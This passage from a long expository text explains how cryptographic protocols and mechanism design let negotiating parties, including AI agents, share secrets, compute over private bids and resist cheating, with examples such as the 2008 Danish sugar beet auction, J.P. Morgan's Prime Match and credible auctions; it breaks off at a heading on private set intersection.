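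Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, call an equilibrium k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can make even one of its members better off. This also covers a coalition in which only one member gains, perhaps because it has hijacked the others or pays them. If all n shares are necessary, their protocol for sharing a secret withstands coalitions of up to n − 1 players, and it also works for two players. As in the protocol by Gordon and Katz, each attempt uses the real secret only with a limited probability. For each player, this probability can be at most

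(payoff if all learn − payoff if none learn) / (highest possible payoff − payoff if none learn).

For the three heirs, that is (20 − 0)/(60 − 0), or 1/3, so they would need about three attempts on average, compared with 27 in the example with α = 1/3. However, each attempt takes more computation if the heirs have no trusted dealer.

Kol and Naor, in *Games For Exchanging Information*, noticed that protocols based on encryption can still break down. If the parties continued for long enough, they could break the encryption used in the first round and would no longer need each other. That round would be the last one that matters, so the argument about last rounds would apply again. Even if a protocol almost never ran that long, perfectly rational players would still reason backwards from that point.

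Kol and Naor's protocol doesn't use encryption. The dealer gives the players shares of different random lengths, and because no player knows how long the others' shares are, none can foresee the last round. The shares have a finite average length but no maximum. Kol and Naor proved that this is unavoidable for two players who only broadcast messages, because no protocol can give both an incentive to cooperate if the shares come from a limited set. Their protocol is an "everlasting" equilibrium, which means that following it remains the best choice however long it has run. In a version for ordinary broadcast, where players speak in turn, a player can still gain a tiny amount by cheating.

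Later work relaxed the conditions further. *Efficient Rational Secret Sharing* (Fuchsbauer, Katz and Naccache) gives protocols that don't need simultaneous messages and can run over networks with unpredictable delays, where Halpern and Teague had thought cooperation impossible. In these protocols, a party has only one legitimate message to send at each point. *Fairness with an Honest Minority and a Rational Majority* (Ong, Parkes and colleagues, 2009) shows that when many self-interested parties and a few honest ones open a secret together, everyone learns it with high probability.

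A protocol that is fair in this game-theoretic sense may still let a party influence the result. Suppose Alice and Bob toss a coin for the car and agree that anyone who quits loses. Alice can bias the coin by keeping the key to her box, but only in Bob's favour. Cleve's theorem still holds, but the bias does no harm because both know who wants which result. The rule doesn't give this protection when one agent doesn't know what the other wants.

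### Replacing a mediator with cryptography

Cryptography can also help players in a game that has nothing to do with secrets. In the game of Chicken, two players decide at the same time whether to dare or give way. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (2000), use these payoffs, with A's first:

| | B gives way | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| A gives way | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
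| A dares | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

If both players toss coins independently, each gets 2.5 on average, because they both dare a quarter of the time. A mediator can raise that average to 3⅓ by picking one of the other three combinations at random and privately telling each player its own move. A player told to dare knows that the other will give way, so it gets 5. A player told to give way knows only that the other is equally likely to dare or to give way, so it expects 2.5 whether it obeys or not. Neither player therefore has a reason to disobey.

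Dodis and colleagues replace the mediator with a protocol:

1. A encrypts the three pairs of moves, shuffles them and sends them to B.
2. B picks one pair and sends back A's move from it, encrypted afresh so that A can't tell which pair it came from.
3. A decrypts its own move. It then reveals B's moves from all three pairs, in the shuffled order, and B reads the one from the pair it picked.

Zero-knowledge proofs show that A shuffled the correct list and that B used one of the pairs. B never sees A's moves, so if B has to give way, it can't tell whether A will dare.

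A learns its move first but gains nothing by quitting, because the two still have to play the game. If A quits after learning that it should give way, B punishes it by daring, and A gets at most 1 instead of the 2.5 it could expect. For this reason, Dodis and colleagues regard early stopping as a problem for cryptography but not for game theory. Two negotiating agents can rely on this only if they will meet again in a situation where one can punish the other.

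The punishment may also be an empty threat. If A quits and dares, B gets 0 by punishing A but would get 1 by giving way, so A might bet that B will give way. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* presents a variant that avoids empty threats in some games. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen later proved in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* that in some two-player games, no cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without empty threats.

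### Where the incentives can fail

To choose α or β, the designer has to know how much each party could gain by cheating. If being the only one to know the location were worth 600 to one heir instead of 60, α would have to be below about 0.16, and the protocol would take at least 1,300 rounds on average. Halpern and Teague answer that an estimate is enough, because the designer can always choose a smaller α. But in the sale, a buyer's gain from cheating depends on what rival sellers would offer, which the buyer keeps private. Abraham and colleagues' protocol works for any payoffs, provided everyone wants to learn the secret and coalitions include less than a third of the players. Two agents can't meet the coalition condition, because one agent is already half of the group.

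Benefits from outside the protocol can be an even bigger problem, because the threat of ending the protocol deters only parties that want the result. If cooperation is worth 10 to the buyer and a rival seller pays the buyer's agent 15 to break off the talks, no choice of β will keep the agent in the protocol. A party may also prefer to give a false input, since it can sometimes work out the true result while the others get a wrong one. Halpern and Teague therefore restrict their result to functions for which the parties want to tell the truth.

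AI agents may not act in line with their payoffs. In bargaining experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, for example, the better-informed agents did worse. Abraham and colleagues allow for a limited number of players with unexpected preferences, such as altruists who want everyone to learn the secret.

Coalitions are the hardest to rule out. Abraham and colleagues consider it reasonable to limit their size because large groups of people are hard to organise. Software agents are much easier to organise. One operator can run a hundred of them under different names, and they can all quit at the same moment without negotiating first.

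## False inputs to a correct computation

An agent that completes a protocol can still cheat by entering a false number, which even the trusted third party P would accept. If the buyer in the sale reports 82 instead of 100 and the seller reports 80, the midpoint price falls from 90 to 81, and the buyer's gain rises from 10 to 19. The computation is still correct for the numbers entered.

Secure computation guarantees the right result only for the numbers the parties enter. Dodis and Rabin explain in *Cryptography and Game Theory* that only honest parties have a "correct" input. For a dishonest party, the definition of security treats whatever number it would have given the trusted party P as its input. A party can also refuse to enter anything, in which case the protocol can stop or use a default value.

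Safeguards against malicious parties don't solve this problem, because they only make the buyer follow the protocol with the 82 it entered. *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* (2025) distinguishes risks during a computation from risks in its input data. Cryptographers call shares with tags "authenticated", but the tags only show that nobody altered the 82 along the way.

A protocol can check whether an input is possible. In the design from *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, the hardware modules stop the computation if an input is outside a declared range. This would block a bid of −5, but it would not detect that a bidder entered 82 instead of 100, since both are valid bids. A stricter check is possible when everyone knows in advance what the input should be. For example, if the parties have approved a particular AI model, the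 program that loads the model's weights computes a hash of the exact data it enters, so the machine's owner cannot substitute another model.

### Lying to keep the answer from others

Parties may have a reason to lie even if no price depends on the result. Suppose three firms with the numbers 12, 7 and 20 compute their total, 39. If Firm 1 enters 22 instead of 12, the protocol outputs 49. Firm 1 subtracts the 10 it added and learns the true total, while its competitors plan with the wrong one.

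Shoham and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Non-cooperative computation*, examined when such lies benefit the liar. They assumed that each party wants above all to learn the correct result, and would prefer that the others don't. Their example is biologists who have each deciphered part of a genome. Each needs the whole sequence to publish, but would rather be the only author. A function is non-cooperatively computable if no party can do better than to report its true input and believe the announced answer, provided the others do the same.

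For functions of yes-or-no inputs, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, a party can profit from a lie in two situations:

- **Its input always reverses the result.** This is the case with XOR, which is 1 if the number of 1s is odd. A party can report the opposite of its true bit and then reverse the announced answer.
- **Its input already settles the result.** With AND, a party that has a 0 knows that the answer is 0. It loses nothing by reporting 1, and if all the others have a 1, they get the wrong answer.

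In the test of whether two parties are willing to cooperate, an unwilling party could therefore make a willing one believe that both are.

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that a yes-or-no function is safe if neither situation can arise. A majority vote among three parties is safe. If a party with a 1 reports 0 and hears that the majority is 0, it can't tell whether the other two both have a 0 or whether its lie changed the result. But with only two parties, each holding one bit, every function that depends on their inputs allows one of these lies.

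The organiser can make AND safe by paying a small amount to anyone who reports 0. A party with a 0 then prefers to tell the truth. A party with a 1 could collect the payment by lying, but it would then always receive 0 as the result and could no longer learn the true one. Payments don't help with XOR if the inputs are independent. If the inputs are correlated, so that each party's bit is a clue to the others' bits, the organiser can make every yes-or-no function safe by basing payments on the combination of reports.

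With larger numbers, finding the maximum or minimum requires payments, but finding the median does not. *Sharing Information with Competitors* (2018) extends the theory to other functions and allows the organiser to give different parties different answers. McGrew, Porter and Shoham add two motives, the wish to hide one's own input and to discover other people's. Halpern and Teague note that these limits apply even with a trusted third party.

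### Rules that reward the truth

A set of rules is incentive-compatible if it is in each participant's interest to report their true valuation. The best-known example is the second-price auction, or Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. According to Brown University's *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025), bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy: no other bid ever does better.

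Suppose an item in a second-price auction is worth 100 to a bidder. If the highest rival bid is 90, the bidder pays 90 whether it bids 95, 100 or 150, but with a bid of 85 it would lose the auction and miss a gain of 10. If the highest rival bid is 110, the bidder could win only by bidding more than 110, and it would then lose 10. Its bid determines whether it wins but not the price it pays. The bidders have to trust that the second-highest bid is real, because a seller that could see the bids might invent one just below the highest. A joint computation removes that opportunity by hiding the bids from the seller.

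One could try the same idea with one buyer and one seller. If the buyer's limit exceeded the seller's floor, the buyer would pay the floor and the seller would receive the limit. Neither could improve its price by lying. But with a limit of 100 and a floor of 80, the buyer pays 80 and the seller receives 100, so someone else has to contribute 20.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no rules can avoid this kind of difficulty. Their theorem concerns one buyer, one seller and one indivisible object. Each side knows its own valuation and treats the other's as an independent random number. Every value within a certain range is possible, and the two ranges overlap. Both sides care only about their average profit. Under these conditions, no rules can have all four of these properties:

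1. Telling the truth is each side's best choice if the other side is truthful.
2. Neither side expects to lose by taking part, given its own valuation.
3. No outsider adds money.
4. The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller, and never when the buyer values it less.

A trading rule can have any three of four properties, which are being truthful, efficient, self-financing and acceptable to everyone taking part. The midpoint rule would be efficient if both sides told the truth, but it gives them a reason to lie. The economists d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet found rules that are truthful, efficient and self-financing, but some people would rather stay away because they expect to lose. With a large enough subsidy, a rule can have every property except self-financing. If both valuations are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 120, the subsidy must average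 at least 20 per pair, which equals the average gain from efficient trade between them.

The assumptions about the parties matter too. If the seller's floor is always below 50 and the buyer's limit always above 60, they can trade at 55. If the floor is either 1 or 4 and the limit either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 works, because the only worthwhile sale is between a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that two parties can also trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk, or if their wealth affects their valuations strongly enough. The paper also recounts that trade becomes almost fully efficient when there are many buyers and sellers.

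Keeping the bids secret does not get around the theorem. Myerson and Satterthwaite already let both sides report confidentially to a broker, so a protocol that replaces the broker can at best do equally well. More complicated bargaining doesn't help either. Suppose two agents had a way of haggling that achieved all four properties. A broker could ask for their true valuations, work out how each agent would have haggled, and carry out the resulting deal. An agent that gained by lying to this broker would also have gained by haggling differently. Any result that rational agents can reach by haggling can therefore also be reached by reporting truthfully to a broker. Economists call this the revelation principle, and the theorem already covers truthful reports to a broker.

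### How much trade is lost

Chatterjee and Samuelson studied the midpoint rule with sealed offers in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Static Applications with Incomplete Information* works out what rational parties would offer if all valuations between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The same steps work with a range from 0 to 120:

1. Suppose the seller's possible asks are spread evenly, starting at a lowest ask a. A buyer with limit v that raises its bid p by a tiny amount makes slightly more sales, each worth v − p. It also pays half of the increase in all the sales it would have made anyway, whose number is proportional to p − a. At the best bid, the two effects cancel out, so v − p = (p − a)/2, or p = (2v + a)/3.
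2. For a seller with floor c, the same reasoning gives a best ask of (2c + b)/3, where b is the buyer's highest possible bid.
3. The lowest ask comes from a seller with a floor of 0, so a = b/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer with a limit of 120, so b = (240 + a)/3. Together, these equations give a = 30 and b = 90.

The buyer therefore bids two thirds of its limit plus 10, and the seller asks for two thirds of its floor plus 30. With a limit of 100 and a floor of 80, the bid is about 76.7 and the ask about 83.3, so there is no sale, although both sides would have gained from one. If the floor were 60, the ask would be 70 and they would trade at about 73.3.

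In general, the agents trade only if the limit exceeds the floor by at least 30, a quarter of the range. About 44 percent of worthwhile sales fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the agents lose only about 16 percent of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that for valuations distributed this way, no trading rules produce larger gains on average unless an outsider pays a subsidy or someone has to take part at an expected loss.

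The agents could get the same results with truthful reports. A joint computation would output a sale only if the limit exceeds the floor by at least 30, and would set the price at a third of the sum of the limit, the floor and 60. For 100 and 60, this again gives about 73.3. But the agents must accept "no deal" as final, because if they expect to bargain again, they may have a reason to lie the first time.

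A simpler option is to fix a price of 60 in advance and let each side accept or refuse. Neither side can gain by lying, but the parties lose a quarter of the possible gains. With a broker that maximises its own profit, a sale would happen only if the gap were at least 60. Replacing such a broker with a joint computation can therefore lead to more sales, though not to every worthwhile one.

### Inputs signed by a source

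The agents don't have to rely on incentives when someone else has a record of an input's true value. Gopalakrishna uses the term "source integrity" for the assurance that a number in a proof matches that record. Without it, the trading firm's agent could commit to a smaller amount than the order contains.

Gopalakrishna describes two ways to close this gap. In the preferred one, the software that makes the proof runs next to the order system, which signs the commitment, and the agent never sees the amount. In the other, which requires fewer changes to the order system, the agent receives the amount and a signature that ties it to the commitment. In both cases, the firm must block every order that arrives without a valid proof, because a dishonest agent would otherwise skip the proof.

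Digital credentials work in a similar way. An authority signs a person's date of birth, and the person's device proves that the signed date is at least 18 years ago. The 2024 EU regulation that created the European Digital Identity Wallet calls on member states to use such techniques, including zero-knowledge proofs. Credentials can also cover claims that don't fit a formula. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* mentions πCreds, a system that runs a language model in an enclave to derive credentials from authenticated text and other unstructured data.

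In a joint computation, a signature helps only if the party enters the signed number. A party could show a signed 100 but enter 82. To rule this out, the party can commit to its input, prove in zero knowledge that the commitment contains the signed number, and run the protocol on that commitment.

Data from an ordinary website is harder to authenticate. During a secure connection, the website proves its identity but usually doesn't sign the pages it sends. It protects them with secret keys that the visitor also has, so the visitor could forge a page showing a higher bank balance. One solution is to split the visitor's keys between the visitor and the verifier, who use secure multiparty computation to run the connection together. The visitor has to commit to the encrypted page before getting the verifier's part of the keys, so it can't use them to forge the page. The visitor can then decrypt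 the page and prove a claim about it, such as "the balance is at least 90", without showing the rest. This convinces the verifier, but anyone else has to trust that the verifier and the visitor didn't forge the page together.

A signature shows what the source stated, which may be wrong or out of date. An account holder may have spent the money an hour after the balance was signed. A party can also choose which records to show. This matters little for a claim such as "I have at least 90", since leaving out an account can only make the total smaller, but a company could prove "I owe at most 90" by omitting some of its debts.

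### Tying a proof to the program that read the value

A verifier may also want to know which program read the value from the record. An enclave can provide an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the program running inside. If an agent merely sends an attestation along with a proof, it could combine a genuine attestation for one amount with a proof about another. Gopalakrishna's system prevents this by tying each to the other:

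1. The verifying gateway issues a one-time number for the request, which both the attestation and the proof must use.
2. The program in the enclave reads the amount and commits to it. The attestation includes a hash of the commitment, the rule, the one-time number and the order reference.
3. The prover includes a hash of the attestation when it computes the challenge for its proof, as in the Fiat–Shamir method. The proof is then valid only with that attestation.

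The firm also signs a fingerprint of the approved program, so a compromised agent cannot substitute its own program. Each new version has a new fingerprint, which the firm must approve.

Gopalakrishna tested this construction only with a mock attestation authority. The authority's signing key came from a publicly known starting value, so anyone could have forged its attestations. The tests showed that the software accepts matching pairs and rejects mismatched ones, but they provide no evidence of security against someone who controls the machine. They also don't show how long it would take to check real attestations, which would be several kilobytes long, much longer than the proof.

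Even a genuine attestation would not show that the program received the right data. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, for example, have no network connection of their own, so all data passes through a host machine that might alter it. To prevent this, Gopalakrishna proposes an encrypted connection from the order system into the enclave, where the approved program would have a built-in way to recognise the order system. The host could then delay or block the data but not read or change it. Gopalakrishna has specified this connection but not yet built it.

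### Inputs that no source can sign

No outside record shows the most a buyer would pay. A bank's signed statement that the buyer has 100 shows that the buyer can pay that much, but the buyer may value the item at only 85. If the buyer is an agent, its employer can sign a budget of 82, and the agent can prove that it entered that figure. However, the employer has the same reason as the agent to understate the figure.

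Records can support part of a valuation. A manufacturer could use signed invoices to prove what it paid for materials, and the parties could agree on a price based on that cost. But the lowest price it would accept also depends on what else it could do with the goods, such as selling them to a customer it expects next week. For that part of the valuation, the agents still need rules that reward telling the truth, and those rules cause some loss of trade.

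Plans are just as hard to authenticate. Suppose a seller offers a discount to buyers that don't intend to resell the item. A buyer can commit to a written plan and later prove that it hasn't changed the text, but it may never have meant to follow the plan. The seller could instead ask for a deposit that the buyer loses if it resells the item within a year. The seller would then need to verify whether a resale happened, which may leave a record, instead of what the buyer intended.

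## Auctions and bargaining over secret bids

When one buyer faces one seller, each can move the price by shading its bid. In a market with a thousand traders, a single bid hardly affects the price, so traders have little reason to shade. But they may still refuse to show their bids to whoever runs the market. Danish sugar beet farmers had this problem in 2008, and they solved it with the first large practical use of secure multiparty computation.

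### The Danish sugar beet auction

In *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues describe a national exchange they built for Danish farmers to trade sugar beet contracts. Several thousand farmers held these contracts with Danisco, the country's only sugar beet processor. They could already sell the contracts to one another but rarely did. When the EU drastically cut its support for beet production, the contracts had to move quickly to the farms where beets were most profitable.

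It was hard to decide who should run the auction. A bid reveals how productive a farm is and how well it is doing financially. Danisco was renegotiating its contracts with the farmers and could have used this information against them. Even the fear of this might have changed how farmers bid. The growers' association, DKS, could not run the auction without Danisco, which administered the quantities in the contracts and held some of them as security for farmers' debts. A consultancy would have been very expensive, and the two sides would still have had to agree on who could see the bids and who was responsible for a leak. A sealed hardware box would also have needed a trusted administrator.

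Three servers shared the auctioneer's job. Danisco ran one, DKS another and the researchers the third. Each bidder's computer split the bid into shares and encrypted them, so no server held a readable bid.

The exchange was a double auction, in which many buyers and sellers trade at a single price. Bidders state how much they would buy or sell at each possible price. In an example from ERCIM News, a farmer offers to buy 100 tons at any price up to 700 kroner, and 300 tons at any price up to 400. As the price rises, total demand falls and total supply grows. The clearing price is the price at which the two are equal, or as close as possible.

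The auction allowed 4,000 prices. For each price, the servers could add up demand and supply without exchanging messages. They then compared the two totals at the middle price. If demand was larger, the clearing price was in the upper half of the range. Otherwise, it was in the lower half. Each comparison halved the range, so about 12 were enough to find the clearing price, since 2¹² is 4,096. The servers could safely publish the result of every comparison, because anyone who knows the final price can work out that demand was larger below it and supply was larger above it.

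On 14 January 2008, representatives of the three organisations each plugged a USB stick with a secret key into a laptop and typed a password. The 1,229 bidders could each submit one bid to buy and one to sell. Each bid contained 4,000 numbers, for a total of about 9 million. The three laptops took about half an hour, most of it spent decrypting the shares. The bidders traded about 25,000 tons of production rights.

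The system was designed for semi-honest servers. Any two of them could have pooled their shares and read every bid. Bogetoft and colleagues considered this acceptable because none of the three organisations seriously suspected the others of an active attack. Each wanted to avoid responsibility for storing sensitive data. The system also had no protection against cheating bidders, who could have sent malformed numbers and made the computation fail. The researchers had designed a defence, but it would have slowed the system down. They judged the risk small because bidders wanted the auction to work and would have had to rewrite the bidding software to attack it.

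In a simpler design, one server would have removed the names from the bids and another would have decrypted them. But this would have revealed how much farmers as a group would trade at every price, not just the final one, which is valuable information for a monopolist like Danisco when it plans its capacity.

In a survey after they had submitted their bids, 78 percent of the farmers who responded agreed that confidentiality was important to them, 3 percent disagreed and the rest didn't know. Bogetoft and colleagues acknowledge that this shows farmers wanted secrecy but doesn't show that they preferred multiparty computation as the way to provide it. Most of them would not have known what multiparty computation was.

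### What has run with real money since

Talviste (2015) reports in *Practical Applications of Secure Multiparty Computation* that the beet auction ran again in later years. Energiauktion.dk, where small and medium-sized Danish companies buy electricity, used the same approach but ran its servers in Amazon's cloud instead of on laptops in one local network. Partisia, which the auction team founded, lists among its market projects a 2015 Norwegian sale of radio spectrum for 878 million kroner and a 2019 venue for trading large blocks of digital assets. Much of its later work, however, is on managing cryptographic keys and analysing health data.

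The best-documented system since 2020 is at the bank J.P. Morgan. The bank looks for pairs of clients who want to buy and sell the same stock, because a trade between them doesn't move the market price. It used to send clients a list of stocks it wanted to trade, but the list hinted at other clients' recent trades, and some asked the bank to leave theirs out. *Prime Match* (Polychroniadou, Asharov and colleagues, 2023) describes the replacement, which has been in production since September 2021. For each stock, the bank and a client jointly compute the smaller of the quantities they want to trade. If the bank wants to sell 200 shares and the client wants to buy 100, both learn that they can trade 100. If there is no match, a client that wanted to buy can infer only that the bank had too few shares for sale, or none.

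Prime Match runs every 30 minutes for 10 to 60 clients and handles roughly ten stocks per second. In a test with two clients and 5,000 stocks, it took about 22 minutes. It protects against malicious clients but assumes the bank is semi-honest. Polychroniadou and colleagues argue that this is enough because regulators watch the bank closely and the bank would not risk its reputation.

Renegade is a dark pool for cryptocurrencies, a venue where traders don't show their orders to the market. It opened in September 2024 on Arbitrum, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, according to The Block's *On-chain dark pool Renegade goes live on Arbitrum* (2024). Two traders' wallets run a joint computation to check whether their orders match. According to zkSecurity, which audited the system, this computation also produces a zero-knowledge proof. The trade can then settle on the blockchain without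 revealing the traders' balances or other orders.

In January 2026, the encryption company Zama sold its own token in an auction on Ethereum. Each bid had a public price and an encrypted amount. Zama's *118M Committed for the First Encrypted ICO on Ethereum* (2026) explains that homomorphic encryption allowed the clearing price to be found without decrypting the amounts. Catenaa's *Zama Raises $118M in Encrypted Ethereum ICO* (2026) reports 11,103 participants, 24,697 bids and 880 million tokens sold at 5 cents each. Sales therefore came to $44 million, while the $118 million in the headline is the amount bidders committed.

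| System | What stays secret | Where the price comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Danish beet auction, 2008 | Quantities at every price | Secret bids |
| Prime Match, since 2021 | Stocks and quantities | Set outside the protocol |
| Renegade, since 2024 | Orders and balances | Midpoint of the best bid and offer on Binance, a large exchange |
| Zama's token sale, 2026 | Amounts | Public prices combined with secret amounts |

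None of the three recent systems accepts secret prices from participants and bargains on their behalf. Including prices makes matching harder because it requires many more comparisons. Polychroniadou and colleagues note that no private dark pool is yet fast enough for high-frequency trading.

### Why so few auctions use it

Newer protocols are much faster than the Danish one, though an occasional auction doesn't need that speed. In *Cryptobazaar* (Jovanovic, Kavousi and colleagues, 2026), each bidder encodes its bid as a row of 0s and 1s, with one place for every price. The bidders jointly compute the OR of all the rows, place by place. The highest price with a 1 in the result is the highest bid, and zero-knowledge proofs show that everyone followed the rules. With 1,024 bidders and 128 prices, the computation takes less than half a second on a laptop, not counting the time to send messages,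 and each bidder needs only 32 kilobytes of data. The protocol doesn't require an honest majority, and it needs the auctioneer only to keep the auction going.

Even so, Divvi Up's *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* describes real deployments as "vanishingly rare" because the systems are costly, hard to configure and awkward to run. De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) also cite cost, especially for protection against malicious parties, and add that developers have little guidance on choosing a protocol. In *Cross-Chain Sealed-Bid Auctions Using Confidential Compute Blockchains*, Gebele, Öz and colleagues (2025) avoid computationally heavy cryptography by computing the winner in enclaves.

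The deployments suggest that organisation is at least as big an obstacle. Someone has to find several operators that are independent of each other and willing to run servers. In 2011, an Estonian association of technology companies used multiparty computation to compare its members' finances. According to Talviste, three companies hosted the servers, but for lack of resources one person administered all of them and could potentially have rebuilt the secret data. After two rounds, the board no longer felt the need for the extra privacy and switched to a more open method.

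J.P. Morgan's system was first demonstrated in 2019 and was approved for production only after a long process. Polychroniadou and colleagues report that clients demanded no heavy installation, very little computation on their own machines, no contact with other clients, and peer review of the method. The Danish auction was cheap for Danisco and the farmers partly because a research team did the work for free. Bogetoft and colleagues concede that this leaves its commercial viability open, but note that later auctions can reuse the software.

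### Sellers that invent bids

If a seller sees bids of 5 and 10 in a second-price auction, it can invent a bid of 9 and charge the winner that instead of 5. The economists Akbarpour and Li call an auction credible if the seller cannot gain from cheating in ways that no individual bidder could detect. They proved that no one-round auction can be credible and truthful and also earn the seller as much as possible, a result that *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) summarises. The familiar formats, with the best reserve price, each lack one property:

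| Auction | Truthful | One round | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ascending | Yes | No | Yes |

In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so a seller gains nothing by inventing a rival bid. In an ascending auction, a seller that invents a higher bid risks the real bidder dropping out. But an ascending auction can take many rounds, and online advertising auctions have to finish in milliseconds. Major advertising exchanges have therefore moved from second-price to first-price auctions, where bidders have to shade their bids, or bid less than the item is worth to them.

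Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, get around the trilemma with a two-round auction. In the first round, every bidder sends the seller a commitment to its bid, and the seller forwards all the commitments to every bidder. In the second, the bidders open their commitments. The seller can still add fake bidders, but it has to choose their bids before it sees the real ones. If the seller had to open every fake bid, those bids would only act as a reserve price, which a seller may set anyway.

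An auction can't require every bid to be opened, because real bidders sometimes lose their connection. Suppose there is one real buyer, whose value is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the reserve price is 1. An honest seller earns 1, but a dishonest one can commit to a fake bid of 2. If the buyer bids 2, the seller opens the fake bid, and the buyer wins the tie and pays 2. If the buyer bids 1, the seller leaves the fake bid closed and collects 1. The dishonest seller therefore earns 1.5 on average.

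Ferreira and Weinberg's remedy is a fine for every unopened bid, paid to the winner. With a fine of 1, a seller who has placed a fake bid earns nothing when the buyer bids 1, because leaving the fake bid unopened costs as much as the sale brings in, and opening it prevents the sale. Cheating now earns 1 on average, the same as selling honestly.

The size of the fine needed depends on how bidders' values are distributed. If very high values are rare enough, as when values are spread evenly over a range, a fine equal to the best reserve price is sufficient for any number of bidders. But no fine is large enough if the probability that a buyer's value exceeds x is 1/x for every x above 1. An honest seller then earns 1 on average, whatever price it sets. A dishonest seller can earn at least 9.8 on average by committing to ten enormous fake bids, each far higher than the last. If the real bid is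 higher than some of the fake ones, the seller opens only those and pays the fine for any it leaves unopened. This rarely happens, because a real bid rarely reaches even the lowest fake one. Otherwise the seller opens all the fake bids and pays no fine.

This auction makes the seller credible but doesn't keep bids secret, because every bidder eventually sees all of them. A joint computation can hide the losing bids, and it also prevents selective opening if nobody can withdraw a bid after entering it. But if the bidders run the computation themselves, its security shouldn't depend on most of them being honest, since the seller could register thousands of fake bidders and become the majority.

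### Secret prices and secret rules

Sellers also have secrets, such as their costs, which a buyer can often work out from the price if it knows what the seller believes about demand. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023; first titled *Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms*) shows how a seller can commit to a price, or to a whole set of rules, without revealing it.

According to one story, Goethe wanted to find out how much his publisher valued one of his works. He gave his lawyer a secret reserve price and asked the publisher for an offer. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that and conceal how much more it would have paid.

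A commitment can replace the lawyer. Suppose the seller commits to each binary digit of a price of 80, and the buyer then says it values the item at 70. The seller has to prove that the price is higher than 70, so at least 71. In binary, 80 is 1010000 and 71 is 1000111. A number is at least 71 if, for every 1 in 71, it has a 1 in the same place or in a higher place where 71 has a 0. The first 1 in 80 is in the same place as the first 1 in 71, and the second 1 in 80 is in a higher place than the other three, where 71 has a 0. The seller proves each of these either-or claims without showing which part is true, much as an agent can prove that a digit is 0 or 1. If the buyer had said 90, the seller would have opened the commitment and sold at 80.

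The buyer has no reason to lie in a single sale, because its answer cannot change the price. But the seller learns the buyer's exact valuation, which it could use in their next negotiation.

The seller can also prove that its hidden rules make honesty the buyer's best strategy. In one example from the paper, a buyer pays s₁ for a 50 percent chance of getting the item and a further s₂ to make it certain. The buyer gets the 50 percent chance if half its stated value is at least s₁, and gets the item for certain if that half is also at least s₂. Suppose s₁ is 50 and s₂ is 30. A buyer that values the item at 90 gets nothing if it is honest, because 45 is less than 50. If it claims a value of 100, it gets the item for 80 and gains 10. Canetti and colleagues show that truth-telling is always best exactly when s₁ is at most s₂. The seller can therefore commit to both prices and prove this inequality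 before the buyer says anything.

The general method covers any rules and any property that one can state precisely. An employer could prove that a contract pays a fixed share of net revenue and makes the work worthwhile, without revealing the share. The proofs in the simple pricing examples can run on a smartwatch.

### What "no deal" reveals

Two agents that bargain in secret also learn something when they fail to agree. Suppose the buyer's limit is 70 and the seller's floor is 80. How much each learns depends on the protocol:

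| Protocol | What the buyer learns | What the seller learns |
|---|---|---|
| The seller commits to a price of 80 and the buyer states its limit | The price is above 70 | The limit is 70 |
| A joint computation checks whether the limit is at least the floor | The floor is above 70 | The limit is below 80 |
| A joint computation allows a sale only if the limit exceeds the floor by at least 30 | The floor is above 40 | The limit is below 110 |

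The last rule reveals the least, but it makes "no deal" hard to accept. If all valuations from 0 to 120 are equally likely, a buyer with a limit of 100 that hears "no deal" knows that the seller's floor is between 70 and 120. There is then a 60 percent chance that both sides would have gained from a sale. The buyer will want to try again, but the rule gives agents a reason to report their true limits only if "no deal" is final.

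If a seller published its floor in encrypted form and went offline, leaving each buyer to run the computation alone, a buyer could discover the floor by privately testing one limit after another. Almashaqbeh, Benhamouda and colleagues (2021), in *Gage MPC*, note that the last bidder in any such auction can find out the highest earlier bid. They avoid the leak by paying outsiders to do part of the computation through a blockchain, which makes the security depend on an assumption about money.

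Developers have begun to offer these tools to AI agents. Silence Laboratories' *Introducing AP3* presents an open protocol that adds multiparty computation to Agent2Agent, a standard for communication between AI agents. It lists "negotiated pricing" among the results agents could share without revealing their inputs, but gives no results from an actual negotiation. Yao described oblivious negotiation more than 40 years ago, and the computation would take only seconds, but there seems to be no published case of AI agents settling a price this way with real money.

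## Finding a shared deal with private set intersection

Most contracts settle more than a price. A supplier and a manufacturer also have to agree on a delivery date, payment terms and a warranty, and each would accept only some combinations. If each agent lists every combination it would accept, the possible deals are the ones on both lists. Private set intersection is a type of secure multiparty computation that finds these shared items and reveals nothing else about either list, except usually its length. In many protocols, only one party, the receiver, gets the result. *PEPSI* (2023) notes that the parties can run the protocol again with their roles swapped so that both get it, but the first receiver could refuse the second run once it has the result.

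### Why exchanging hashes fails

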